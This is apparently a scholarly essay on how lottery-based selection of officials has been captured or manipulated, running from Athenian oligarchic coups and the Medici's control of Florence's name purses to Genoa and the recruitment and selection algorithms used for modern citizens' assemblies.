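Oligarchs overthrew the democracy in 411 and 404 BC without needing to rig the Council's draw either time. In 411, as Thucydides recounts in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), the Assembly and the Council went on meeting but discussed only what the conspirators had approved. The conspirators supplied the speakers and reviewed their speeches in advance, and people who objected were soon killed. The drafting committee set up by the Assembly then removed both of the main controls on the agenda by requiring the prytanes to put any motion for "public safety" to a vote and abolishing the suit against illegal proposals.

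The new rulers, called the Four Hundred, walked into the council chamber with hidden daggers and 120 armed supporters. They told the councillors to take their pay for the rest of the year and leave, and the councillors went without protest. Thucydides says the Four Hundred then drew lots to choose prytanes from among themselves. He was in exile at the time and must have relied on informants. Aristotle makes the change sound much more like an orderly constitutional reform, but agrees that the Council left before its term ended.

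The Thirty chose people more carefully. Aristotle says they appointed a new Council and other magistrates from a thousand preselected candidates. They also promised 3,000 citizens a share in government, but delayed publishing the list and kept removing and adding names. Many of the old councillors may have been willing to cooperate. In Lysias's *Against Agoratus* (1930 translation), a prosecutor says that most members of the last Council before the coup sat again under the Thirty. He adds that at trials before the later Council, members had to place their votes openly on tables in front of the Thirty.

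Even in normal times, people not chosen by lot held much of the power. Athenians elected their generals and could re-elect them indefinitely, but a man could hold most lottery offices only once. Elections didn't guarantee honesty either. Taylor quotes the writer Isocrates' complaint that bribery carried the death penalty, yet the Athenians elected the most blatant offenders as generals. A skilled speaker could have power without holding office, because any citizen could address the Assembly.

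Practised speakers could also dominate the Council from inside. In Demosthenes's *Against Androtion* (1935 translation), the prosecutor claims that Androtion and a few associates had treated the council chamber as their private property, while an ordinary member might make no speeches, propose nothing and miss most of the meetings. The prosecutor had a motive to say so, since he wanted the jury to convict Androtion without feeling that it was insulting 500 fellow citizens. But Xenophon, who was giving practical advice rather than arguing a case, told cavalry commanders to work with the speakers in the Council, as Hansen points out in *"Rhetores" and "Strategoi" in Fourth-Century Athens* (1983). Xenophon evidently assumed that a few councillors had more influence than the rest.

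## Florence: a fair draw from a controlled list of names

For most of the period from 1328 to 1495, Florence chose its highest officials by lot. Athens examined men after drawing their names, but in Florence a commission decided beforehand whose names could go into the draw. A group that controlled the list of names could therefore control the government without tampering with the draw, as the Medici largely did after 1434. Clerks recorded the draws in registers that still survive. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, no other electoral system of that age is known to have left such detailed records.

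The most powerful body was the Signoria, which consisted of eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice who served together for two months. Two colleges advised it, one of 12 men who served for three months and one of 16 who served for four. The three bodies had 37 seats in total, but the terms were so short that the city had to make 150 appointments a year. The Signoria also controlled the agenda. Two larger councils, also drawn by lot, voted on its bills. Sintomer (2010) notes in *Random Selection, Republican Self-Government, and Deliberative Democracy* that these councils couldn't propose bills and that their members could speak only in favour of the Signoria's.

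Most residents could not serve, because full citizens were essentially the members of the 21 recognised guilds, who numbered 7,000 to 8,000 in a city of about 90,000 in the early fourteenth century. *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)* (Klapisch-Zuber, 2004) describes other formal restrictions. The highest offices were closed to families linked to the Ghibellines, the losing side in an older conflict, and to the magnates, families that the city had listed by name because it feared their violence. Wage workers who were subject to a guild without belonging to it had no political rights. In 1378 the wool workers, known as the Ciompi, revolted and won guilds of their own, and officials drew one Signoria partly from a new purse for trades that had never been organised, but these changes did not last.

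### From nomination to office

The process began with nominations. Groups in the districts and guilds separately listed men they considered fit for office, and officials then merged the lists (Tanzini 2019, in *Langages et pratiques du tirage au sort dans la vie publique*). This stage was fairly open. Sintomer reports that the lists named three-quarters of the citizens in 1343 and more than 5,000 men in 1411.

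The next stage, called the scrutiny, was much stricter. A commission voted in secret on each name, and only about 800 men passed in 1343 and a little over 1,000 in 1411. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes the commission as the men then holding the highest offices and 80 prominent citizens they selected. Each government therefore strongly influenced who could succeed it. Sintomer describes Florentine elections of this kind as co-option by the political elite.

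Sintomer says a man needed two-thirds of the votes to get on the list, while Belloc and colleagues say he needed a majority. The difference affects how easily a group could keep an enemy off it. In a commission of 117 (the 37 office holders and the 80 others), a two-thirds rule would let any 40 members block a man, while his friends would need 78 votes to approve him. Under a majority rule, each side would need 59.

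Officials wrote the approved names on slips of paper, rolled them up and placed them in leather purses. There were separate purses for different offices, for different districts, and for the seven major guilds and the fourteen minor ones, and a man could have slips in several of them. The purses were kept in a chest with three locks at the church of Santa Croce. A Franciscan, the head of a Cistercian monastery and a senior judicial official, who was always a foreigner, each held one key. Tanzini cites a chronicler's report that officials opened the ballot boxes from the scrutiny in a place that six friars from outside Florence had chosen and that voters could not enter.

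These precautions made it hard to tamper with the slips, but they also hid the commission's decisions. Citizens were not allowed to know what was in the purses, so a man whose name was never drawn might not know whether he had been unlucky or the commission had rejected him.

Shortly before a term ended, officials took the chest to the government palace and opened it in front of the Signoria and the two colleges. A notary drew a name. That man had been "seen", but he was not "seated" until the notary had checked that he could serve. The notary passed over men who had died, left the city or owed taxes. A standard-bearer of justice had to be at least 40 and the others at least 30. A man also had to wait a year before holding the same office again, and he couldn't serve if a close relative was in office or had just left it. If he failed any of these tests, the notary drew another name.

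A slip could stay in a purse for decades. One that survives from 1431 bears the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who was then 19 and too young for any of these offices. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) records that his name was drawn for the highest offices only once, in 1472, after his death.

How much the draw mattered depended on the length of the list. Klapisch-Zuber reports that the number of men approved for the highest offices varied between about 600 and 2,000 from 1382 to 1433. With 150 seats a year, Florence could in principle seat 700 men once each in less than five years. Seating 2,000 would take more than 13 years, and many men would die first or be drawn in a year when they owed taxes. Tanzini argues that chance had almost disappeared from this system, because the draw decided only the order in which approved men served. That describes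 a short list better than a long one, where the draw also affected which of the men accepted by the commission served at all.

The chronicler Giovanni Villani, writing around 1340, praised the system for bringing peace and order. In the following century the scholar Leonardo Bruni objected that it discouraged men from improving themselves, since a man who had been approved once only had to wait for his name to be drawn. A man who wanted to stay eligible still had to satisfy the next commission, which gave him a reason to please its members rather than the public.

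### What a screened list does to the odds

Suppose 1,000 men are eligible for the Signoria and 300 of them belong to one faction. If a notary draws nine names at random, the faction has a majority when at least five are its members. If the faction has a share *p* of the names, the chance of this is approximately the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. Here *p* is 0.3, so the chance is about 10%.

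If a hostile commission strikes out half of the faction's names, the faction has 150 left out of 850, or just under 18%. Its chance of a majority falls by almost nine-tenths, to about 1%. Every remaining slip is still as likely to be drawn as any other, so someone watching the draw would find nothing wrong with it.

Because Florence drew a new Signoria six times a year, the faction with 30% of the names would have about a 46% chance of winning at least one majority within a year. After the commission's cuts, that chance would fall to about 7%. A faction in power therefore had good reason to fear an honest list, since even a fairly small opposition would probably control the government for two months eventually.

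An outsider could detect the cuts by counting seats only if he knew how many eligible men had belonged to the faction before the cuts, which was hard to establish because alliances shifted. In a year with 54 places on the Signoria, the faction should win about 16 with its full list and fewer than 10 with its reduced one, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce.

The example ignores Florence's quotas by district and guild. From 1343 two priors came from each quarter of the city, and from the end of the 1340s two of the eight came from the minor guilds. A faction whose members all lived in one quarter could fill at most three of the nine seats, however many slips it had. A faction spread across the city would do better. Removing a few names from a small purse could also matter more than removing them from a single large pool.

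### Ways to control the purses

The simplest way to keep a favourable list was to delay the next scrutiny. Florence was supposed to hold one about every five years, but Brown University notes that the group in power could benefit from waiting. If its opponents had grown more popular since the last vote, that would not affect the purses until the next one. A political crisis usually brought the next scrutiny forward.

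A faction that won a scrutiny still had to deal with the names from earlier ones, because men who had passed before kept their rights and the notary drew from the oldest purses first. Officials sometimes combined old purses with new ones, which made it harder for one faction to exclude another quickly but also meant that notaries drew the names of many dead men. Replacing all the purses at once removed that protection. It could be justified as a way to clear out outdated names, and sometimes this was a good reason. After the Black Death of 1348, officials had to read out the names in the purses to find out who was still alive.

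From about 1387, governments also used a small purse of trusted men's names, called the borsellino. It supplied half of the major guilds' priors, which would be three of the eight priors overall. A chronicler wrote that the Signoria chose men it considered very loyal to its regime. Brown University finds further evidence of preselection in the registers, where notaries had to draw fewer names from the borsellino than from the general purse to find someone who could serve. Whoever selected the loyal men would have left out those likely to fail the final checks.

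Three reliable seats greatly improved a ruling faction's chance of a majority. A faction with only 30% of the names in the ordinary purses would have a 10% chance of a majority from nine ordinary draws. If the borsellino guaranteed it three seats, it would need only two of the other six, and its chance would rise to about 58%.

The accoppiatori, the officials in charge of the purses, chose which slips went in and could put in so few that the draw hardly mattered. Florentines had used them to preselect candidates in some cases as early as the 1340s. At the extreme, the accoppiatori filled the offices *a mano*, or by hand, in effect appointing people.

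The registers may show when this happened. For the October elections of 1403, 1433 and 1434, they lack the names of the Signoria and contain a Latin note that the entry is missing. Brown University suggests that officials might have filled those places by hand. The October 1433 election came just after the Medici's enemies had banished Cosimo, the head of the family. If the suggestion is right, both sides were willing to bypass the draw.

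The checks after the draw gave officials another chance to influence who took office. The number of men turned away for unpaid taxes rose in the late 1420s, after the city introduced a much more thorough survey of household wealth. Belloc and colleagues think the survey explains the increase, but they can't rule out that officials sometimes used tax debts as an excuse to exclude political opponents.

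### How the Medici kept the draw

In the 1420s Florence fought expensive wars against Milan and then the neighbouring city of Lucca, and it needed to borrow. Cosimo de' Medici became its largest voluntary lender. The wealth survey of 1427 broadened the tax base, and people who were paying more wanted a share of the offices. In 1431 one influential citizen said that taxes were now well distributed and the one remaining defect was the unjust distribution of offices. Cosimo used his money to build a network of supporters, including families that had not held power before.

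The draw could still surprise both sides. In September 1433 a government that included allies of the rival Albizzi family banished Cosimo. The Signoria drawn a year later included men close to the Medici. It summoned a general assembly of citizens, which approved a balìa, a temporary commission with exceptional powers. The balìa met on 28 September 1434, recalled Cosimo the next day and then exiled the leader of the Albizzi and some of his followers. A new scrutiny followed, with new purses.

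The Medici left the main institutions in place. The notary still drew names, the men he drew still served short terms, and Cosimo seldom held office himself. Rubinstein's *The government of Florence under the Medici (1434 to 1494)* (2023 edition) is the standard history of the complex controls they gradually developed. The accoppiatori were central to these controls, though the Medici did not rely on them every year. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) also stresses the use of balìe, which a government could justify as a response to an emergency and then use to change the electoral lists.

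Historians disagree about how sharp a break this was. *Le régime de Côme de Médicis au moment de son arrivée* (Fubini and Saint-Upéry, 2014) points out that Medici power rested on the same privileged group of citizens that had dominated politics since the 1380s. In their view, the change was that exceptional powers became a regular part of government. An earlier shift may have prepared the way. *Corporatism and consensus in Florentine electoral politics, 1280-1400* (Najemy, 1982) traces Florence's move from an attempted guild republic to a politics of consensus around 1400. Sintomer also describes the rise of a class of full-time politicians who dominated the electoral commissions before the Medici took over.

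Keeping the draw helped the Medici. Belloc and colleagues argue that the family needed enough control to protect its large loans to the city, but would have lost support and tax revenue by taking too many offices. A draw from a controlled list let the Medici share out offices widely. It also gave them an easy favour to offer, because they could put a boy's name in a purse years before he was old enough to serve. After 1434, more men were rejected for being under age. Belloc and colleagues, following Rubinstein, see this partly as a signal to families that they could expect to join the elite later.

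After conspirators tried to assassinate Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo in 1478, a new Council of Seventy took over some of the Signoria's powers. The Medici then depended less on who sat in the Signoria, so controlling the purses became less important.

The regime fell in November 1494, when the French invaded Italy and the Florentines expelled Lorenzo's son Piero. In December a new balìa created a Great Council of more than 3,000 members. The Great Council suspended the draw for the highest offices, and from May 1495 it chose officials through electors, who could not take the posts themselves. But to sit in the council, a man had to show that his name or a close relative's had once been drawn from the purses for one of the highest offices. Decisions by the old scrutiny commissions, including those the Medici had controlled, therefore still determined who could take part. Florentines went on arguing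 about elections and lotteries until 1512, and *Les fèves et le tirage au sort* (2023) notes that their solutions often combined different proposals.

### What 34,546 draws reveal

Belloc and colleagues combined the registers with surveys of household wealth from 1427, 1457 and 1480. The notaries recorded 34,546 draws between 1393 and 1479. These filled 10,375 terms in the highest offices, so fewer than one draw in three put a man in office. They compare three periods: the years up to 1426, 1427 to 1456, and 1457 to 1479.

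If the lists and draws were neutral, a man's surname should have had little bearing on how often he was drawn. Belloc and colleagues tested this for each surname. In the first period, only a handful of families known to belong to a faction were drawn unusually often or rarely, and they came from both sides. In the second period, all the families drawn unusually often whose faction is known were on the Medici side. The same was true in the third period, and the families drawn unusually rarely whose faction is known were all opponents of the Medici.

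The pattern is more convincing than any single result. With 387 families tested in the first period alone, about 19 would look unusual by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But chance would not put nearly all the Medici's friends on one side and their enemies on the other. The two factions' shares of draws and seats also diverged from the end of the 1420s, after being about equal for decades.

The registers show that the whole process had come to favour one faction, but not that anyone cheated in the draw itself. A family with more slips in the purses will come up more often, even if the notary draws them honestly. Some opponents were also in exile, which would have reduced their numbers even if nobody had manipulated the lists.

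The even result before 1427 suggests that the draws treated accepted families fairly evenly, but it doesn't show that the whole system was fair. The study provides much less evidence about how families came to be accepted. Its test covers only families that held at least one office during the period, so it can't detect a family that the commissions had excluded completely. Governments had also been using the borsellino since about 1387.

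The captured lottery had more newcomers than the one before it, so a reformer who looked only at how widely the offices were shared might have thought the Medici were improving the system. In the first period the most successful family, the Ridolfi, held 56 of 3,574 seats, or about 1.6%. Its share fell in both later periods, and overall the seats became, if anything, slightly less concentrated. From 1427 to 1456, 145 families that had held no seats in the first period won about a fifth of all seats. These families were richer on average than the established ones, so the elite widened, but power did not pass to ordinary Florentines.

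To test whether office holders became richer, the study ranks heads of household by the value of their property and compares men who had served different numbers of terms. One additional term was associated with a position about 1 percentile higher in the ranking in 1427, 2.85 higher in 1457 and 4.54 higher in 1480. The difference between the 1427 and 1480 estimates is statistically significant, but the 1457 estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from either.

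For the first period, Belloc and colleagues could test whether office itself made men richer. They treat how often a man's name came up as a matter of luck. If office was profitable, men whose names came up more often should have ended up wealthier, but they did not. The small association in 1427 therefore probably came from differences between the men, not from what they gained in office.

This method doesn't work for the later periods, because a man's political connections affected how often he was drawn. Belloc and colleagues instead adjusted for each man's earlier wealth rank, and the association hardly changed. That makes it less likely that the Medici simply favoured men who were already rich. But the Medici may have given their friends both offices and profitable business, in which case the friends could have grown richer even if the offices paid nothing.

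Records of loans to the city provide more direct evidence of private gain. The Signoria appointed the officials who arranged these loans. In the registers from before 1434 that Belloc and colleagues examined, Medici supporters received about the same interest rates as other lenders. In 1440 and 1441, they received significantly higher rates than other lenders. By then they were also making much larger loans, which might explain part of the difference. The 159 loans in the sample also came from only 28 lenders.

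Using the wealth data, Belloc and colleagues estimate that the Medici's political machine diverted the equivalent of 2.75% to 10.6% of the city's direct taxes. The estimate assumes that a third of the association between office and wealth came from profits of office. They chose that fraction to be cautious, but did not measure it. A later article, *The Medici's quiet coup* (Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, 2024), concludes that holding office changed from a civic duty into a way to accumulate wealth.

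The study's method of identifying factions also limits its findings. It relies on a classification of leading families based on their marriages, business partnerships, friendships and political ties in 1426, a date early enough that later rewards can't have influenced the labels. But families changed sides over the next half-century, and the classification covers only the most important ones, so it probably provides little information about the newcomers whom the Medici brought into office. If many of these newcomers were Medici clients, the study understates Medici control.

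Even with these weaknesses, Florence fits the definition of capture better than most cases. There is good evidence that a particular group deliberately changed the lists, that its friends then received more offices and its enemies fewer, and that its friends also profited from public borrowing. How much other citizens lost is much less certain.

### Genoa: a bias in the rules themselves

Genoa shows that a lottery can favour one side even when officials follow every rule. In 1528 the republic adopted a constitution meant to end a long conflict between its old noble families and those that had risen to power later, who became known as the new nobles. The constitution abolished the two factions in law and assigned every noble to one of 28 clans, or alberghi. Each year officials then drew a Great Council of 400 by lot, with 14 or 15 members from each clan.

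*Much ado about nothing* (Molinari, 2023) simulates these rules using lists of the nobility from 1528. New nobles made up 53% of the first list but had at least a 95% chance of winning a majority in the Great Council.

Most of this advantage came from the size of the council. If 53% of the names in a single pool belong to new nobles, a draw of 400 will contain about 213 of them on average. Chance will typically move that number up or down by only about nine, so it will fall to 200 or below, leaving the new nobles without a majority, less than one time in ten. In a committee of nine, the same 53% would give them a majority only about 57% of the time, so the old nobles would often have been in control.

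Giving each clan the same number of council seats added a smaller advantage for the new nobles. Five clans consisted entirely of new nobles, while some of the largest belonged to famous old families. The Spinola clan had 227 members, so each had roughly a 6% chance of a seat. The Promontorio clan had no old nobles and only 42 members, so each had about a one in three chance. Molinari estimates that without the clans the new nobles would still have had a 91% chance of a majority.

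A united majority on the council could also choose governors, the republic's senior executives. The council elected two of the eight governors every six months, so each council filled four of the positions. To control all eight, the new nobles needed to win two successive councils. Their chance of winning one was at least 95.46%, so their chance of winning both was at least 0.9546 × 0.9546, or about 91%. Old nobles could still block decisions that required two-thirds of the council, but electing officials did not require that much support.

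Molinari assumes that nobles always voted for their own faction and agreed on its candidates. Real politics was less rigid, so the simulation describes what the rules allowed rather than what happened. Within a few years the two factions had informally agreed to alternate the office of doge, the head of state, and to split each pair of governorships between them. The few times they broke this arrangement, there was political turmoil.

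The bias probably wasn't the result of capture. Andrea Doria led the revolt that produced the constitution, and his clan was one of the large old ones that lost out under the equal allocation. He did protect his own power by reserving a permanent seat for himself on the committee that reviewed outgoing governors and doges, but the lottery served his faction poorly. Genoa revised the rules in 1547 to rely less on lotteries, and in 1576 it abolished the system of 28 clans.

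## Who gets into modern assemblies: recruitment data and selection mathematics

Modern organisers' lists shrink mainly because people decline to take part. Organisers don't vote on people's names before the draw the way Florence's commissions did. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2% to 5% of people contacted are willing to join an assembly.

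### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to recommend how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. According to the assembly's website, organisers sent out 30,000 letters from 6 November 2019. They drew 80% of the addresses from the Royal Mail's full list of households and 20% from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Any permanent resident aged 16 or over at one of these addresses could volunteer, except elected politicians, parliamentarians' staff and employees of parties or Parliament.

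Climate Assembly UK's final report records 1,748 positive replies, equal to 5.8% of the addresses invited, and gives the usual British range as 3% to 7%. If the average household had two eligible people, fewer than 3% of the people invited came forward, which is within the range Flanigan and colleagues give.

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits assemblies, then used a computer to select 110 volunteers, with no more than one from any household. The average volunteer therefore had about a 6% chance of being selected. Of the 110, 108 came to the first weekend, and 103 members came to the last. The organisers paid members £150 per weekend and covered travel and, where needed, childcare.

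Other assemblies have had much higher response rates. In *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*, Spada cites a 2017 British assembly on Brexit for which 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted (23.1%) agreed to enter the pool. Spada thinks controversial topics and short events attract more volunteers.

### What quotas correct and what they miss

Volunteers tend to be more educated and more politically active than other people. Differences in opinion between the two groups are harder to measure, because organisers rarely learn what people who ignored the invitation letter think.

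Climate Assembly UK set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education, region and urban or rural residence. It also asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and selected members to match the answers in a national poll. In the poll, 14% of people were not very or not at all concerned, compared with 19 of the 108 members (18%), partly because the organisers had added a few extra in case some dropped out. The assembly over-represented people who were "not very" concerned, with 16 members when the poll implied about 10, and slightly under-represented those who were "not at all" concerned, with three when the poll implied about five.

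If unconcerned people were a third as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up about 5% of the pool. Without this quota, a plain draw would then give them five or six of the 108 seats instead of 15. A commissioning body that wanted ambitious climate policies could improve its chances of getting them by leaving the question about climate concern off the sign-up form. The members could still match the population on age, sex and region.

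Quotas on single traits also don't control combinations of traits. An assembly can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but hardly any young women. Organisers can't fix this by adding a quota for every combination, because there can be far more combinations than seats. In an example from Spada, four traits with five categories each, plus two genders, produce 1,250 combinations.

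Quotas also don't make the people selected from a group typical of that group. The people who fill a quota for those without degrees are still the ones who wanted to spend several weekends discussing policy.

Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 paper proposes a partial remedy: give each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to that person's likelihood of volunteering. If 6% of invited graduates accept and 2% of other people do, each non-graduate in the pool gets three times a graduate's chance of a seat, so everyone in the population starts with about the same chance. Flanigan and colleagues estimate who is likely to volunteer by comparing the pool with public survey data on the whole population. The method can account for combinations of traits, but only traits that both the volunteer form and the survey record. It also assumes that everyone has some chance of accepting, so it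 cannot correct for the absence of people who would never accept.

### When self-selection becomes deliberate

An organised group can take advantage of low response rates. Spada argues that random invitations make this harder than an open call. For example, early in Barack Obama's presidency, the White House let anyone submit questions online and vote on them. After a campaign by NORML, a group that supports legalising marijuana, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned marijuana. Random invitations keep out most of a group's supporters. If 60,000 people are invited in a country of 50 million adults, a group with 1,000 members can expect about one of its members to be invited.

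A larger organisation would do better. Suppose it has 500,000 members, or 1% of adults, and urges them all to accept if invited. About 600 will receive an invitation. If half of them accept, while 3% of other people do, the organisation will supply 300 of roughly 2,080 volunteers, or 14% of the pool, without interfering with the lottery. Quotas for age or education would do little to reduce that share. The 50% acceptance rate is invented, but the example shows why low response rates matter for capture. If 30% of other people accepted, the organisation's share would be under 2%.

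### The recruiter who asked friends and family

The Irish Citizens' Assembly that met from 2016 to 2018 recruited its members door to door rather than by letter. Interviewers for its polling company, RED C, visited homes in randomly chosen areas and recruited 99 ordinary members and 99 substitutes who fitted quotas for age, gender and social class. The assembly paid expenses but no fee, and many people left. The Irish Times' *Who exactly are the citizens in the Citizens’ Assembly?* reported that 17 of the people first recruited never attended a meeting. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page lists 53 replacements after the first meeting.

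In February 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly disclosed that one recruiter had broken the rules when filling vacancies. According to its *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*, RED C had recruited 13 new members before the January meeting, and the recruiter had found seven of them through friends and family and contacted them by phone. All seven attended and voted at the January weekend, which dealt with how Ireland should run referendums.

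The assembly's secretariat discovered this through a random check of recruitment. RED C then audited all its recruitment for the assembly and concluded that the incident was isolated. The assembly removed the seven members, and The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited* reported that the recruiter had been suspended pending a disciplinary process.

The chair, Mary Laffoy, accepted that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined. The questions were about how many referendums to hold at once, how to count votes when there are more than two options, early voting, and voting over several days. Voting over several days had passed with 51%. If 90 members had voted, the count would have been 46 to 44, and removing seven people could have reversed the result, depending on how they had voted.

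There is no sign that the recruiter wanted a particular result. Newstalk's *It has emerged that seven replacement members were recently chosen* quotes the audit, in which the recruiter said that family and friends had been asked whether they knew people who fitted the criteria. This sounds like someone trying to fill quotas quickly over Christmas. It was misconduct but not capture, because no interested group was steering the assembly. Still, one person chose more than half of the new members, and the assembly found out only after those members had voted, so someone with a political motive could have done the same.

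The assembly responded fairly strongly by publishing the audit and marking the affected results, but the company that had made the error also conducted the audit. The Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* reported that opponents of abortion demanded a wider investigation. None of the seven had attended the assembly's earlier meetings on abortion.

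### Meeting the quotas while keeping chances fair

Once the pool is complete, the software chooses a valid panel, one that meets every quota. It can do this by giving each valid panel some probability of selection. A volunteer's chance is then the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include that person. With *n* volunteers and *k* seats, these chances add up to *k*, so one person's chance can rise only if someone else's falls. Equal chances would be *k*/*n* each, but quotas usually make this impossible, so the problem is to get as close to it as they allow.

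Older programs picked one person at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being picked. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested one such program, Legacy, on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of a seat. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. The average chance was 6.4%, but the volunteer least likely to be picked had a chance of at most 0.03%.

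Their alternative, leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Listing every valid panel would take far too long, so the software starts with a few. It works out the fairest way to divide the probability among them, adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no new panel would help. In the pool of 1,727, leximin raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what it would have been if everyone had had an equal chance.

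The Sortition Foundation had used leximin to select more than 40 panels by June 2021. Leximin can reward people who lie about themselves, and it draws from a small set of possible panels. Newer methods have since tried to correct both weaknesses.

### A draw that outsiders can check

Few people can check the selection software, but organisers can let the public check the last step. They convert the probabilities into a list of, say, 1,000 numbered panels, in which a panel may appear more than once. They publish the list with the names removed, then draw three digits from lottery machines in public to choose one. A volunteer who appears on 63 of the 1,000 panels can see that their chance of selection is 6.3%.

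This prevents an organiser from quietly replacing the winning panel with a preferred one, but it doesn't show that the 1,000 panels came from an honest process. An organiser could put an ally on all of them. Anyone could see that this person was certain of a seat, but that wouldn't prove cheating, because the quotas alone can make a volunteer's selection certain. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) examined data from nine assemblies and found that the quotas in four of them guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat. To tell whether the quotas or the organiser had guaranteed a seat, an outsider would need the quotas and the traits of everyone in the pool.

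Each volunteer's chance of selection can also look right when the combinations of people are suspicious. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that many different sets of probabilities over panels give each volunteer the same chance as before, so details of the software determine which set organisers use. Two outspoken allies could each appear on 63 panels, but always together. An outsider could find this by counting pairs, but would still have to work out whether the quotas, the software or somebody's choice caused it.

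### How a false answer changes the odds

Volunteers usually report their own traits, and some answers greatly increase their chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and the organisers reserve 20 seats for a group with only 40 volunteers. If the software treats volunteers within each group equally, each member of that group has a 50% chance of selection. The other 960 people compete for 80 seats, so each has an 8.3% chance. If one of them falsely claims to belong to the small group, their chance rises to 20 in 41, or 49%, almost six times as high. No algorithm can remove this incentive, because every valid panel must include 20 people from the small group.

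Baharav and Flanigan define three kinds of manipulation. A coalition of volunteers can raise one of its own members' chance of selection, lower an outsider's chance, or shift seats from one group to another. If 40 people lie in the example, all three happen. Eighty people then compete for the 20 reserved seats, so each liar's chance triples from 8.3% to 25%, while each real member's chance falls from 50% to 25%. On average, ten of the reserved seats go to people who don't belong to the group.

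The choice of selection algorithm matters when the quotas leave some freedom. Leximin raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, so a volunteer who correctly guesses which traits the panel needs can sometimes guarantee their selection by falsely claiming those traits. Minimising the highest chance instead gives the best protection against lying, but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance.

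Baharav and Flanigan's own method, Goldilocks, penalises both extremes. It chooses the probabilities that minimise

max(*π*) / (*k*/*n*) + (*k*/*n*) / min(*π*),

where max(*π*) and min(*π*) are the highest and lowest individual chances. The first term grows when someone's chance is far above the average, and the second when someone's is far below it. In the example before anyone lies, the average is 10%, so the terms are 50/10 = 5 and 10/8.3 = 1.2.

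They prove that under Goldilocks, with *c* liars among *n* volunteers, the most any liar can gain is roughly proportional to √*c*/*n*, provided that plenty of volunteers share every combination of traits in the pool. For leximin, the worst case is at least proportional to *c*/*n*. If 1% of the pool lies, making the pool four times as large halves the limit for Goldilocks but does not improve leximin's worst case. In seven of the nine real datasets, Goldilocks brought both the highest and the lowest chance within 10% of the best possible values. In the worse of the other two, its highest chance was 38% above the best possible value, while leximin's was 3.5 times the best possible value.

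De Azevedo and Gölz's MaxEntropy, which makes every valid panel equally likely, also gives the best possible protection against all three kinds of manipulation, under certain assumptions about the pool. The assumptions differ from those for Goldilocks, so the two guarantees are hard to compare. MaxEntropy found a panel in 78 of 86 real cases and failed in eight that had unusually many quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz also compared volunteers' chances under four methods in 47 assemblies:

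| Method | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% |

MaxEntropy therefore leaves some volunteers with much lower chances than leximin does, but it does better on traits without quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas at a time and checked whether the panels still met those quotas. The usual versions of leximin and Goldilocks often had no chance of meeting them, because they draw from so few panels. This matters if an organiser has left out an important category. Organisers can combine leximin and MaxEntropy by fixing individual chances with leximin and making everything else as random as possible, although this took too long to compute in many cases.

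A public draw is less precise with MaxEntropy because its list of panels can only be a random sample. With 1,000 volunteers, a list of 10,000 panels will probably show each volunteer's chance of selection to within 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a guaranteed seat but not a small advantage.

These guarantees assume that liars know the algorithm and everyone's traits, which is very pessimistic. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport usually seem to act alone and to claim membership of marginalised groups, especially where the claim is hard to check. Checking documents helps with age or address but not with opinions, so opinion quotas are among the easiest to cheat, even though they may be the best protection against a one-sided pool. A committed climate campaigner could tick "not at all concerned", improve their odds of selection and take a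 seat meant for a sceptic.

### Replacing people who drop out

A panel that meets its quotas when it is drawn may no longer meet them when it convenes, because some groups drop out at higher rates than others. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout rates across three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. They found higher rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with insecure housing and those with the least education.

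Organisers often prepare for dropouts by selecting alternates in advance, sometimes a complete second panel. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their software simulates many possible sets of dropouts and chooses the alternates who would, on average, restore the quotas best. In simulations based on three American assemblies, having half as many alternates as members worked as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool.

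The simulations assumed that each person's estimated chance of dropping out was correct. When Assos and colleagues tested the method against the actual dropouts, it did best in only one of the three assemblies. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, probably because the estimates were poor.

The method also chooses alternates without a lottery, which Assos and colleagues acknowledge could make manipulation much easier. A volunteer who knew which members were likely to leave could claim the traits needed to replace them, and so enter by a predictable route even though the first draw was random. The Irish assembly's recruiter also got people in as replacements, when there was less time and probably less scrutiny.

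### Who chooses the categories and holds the list

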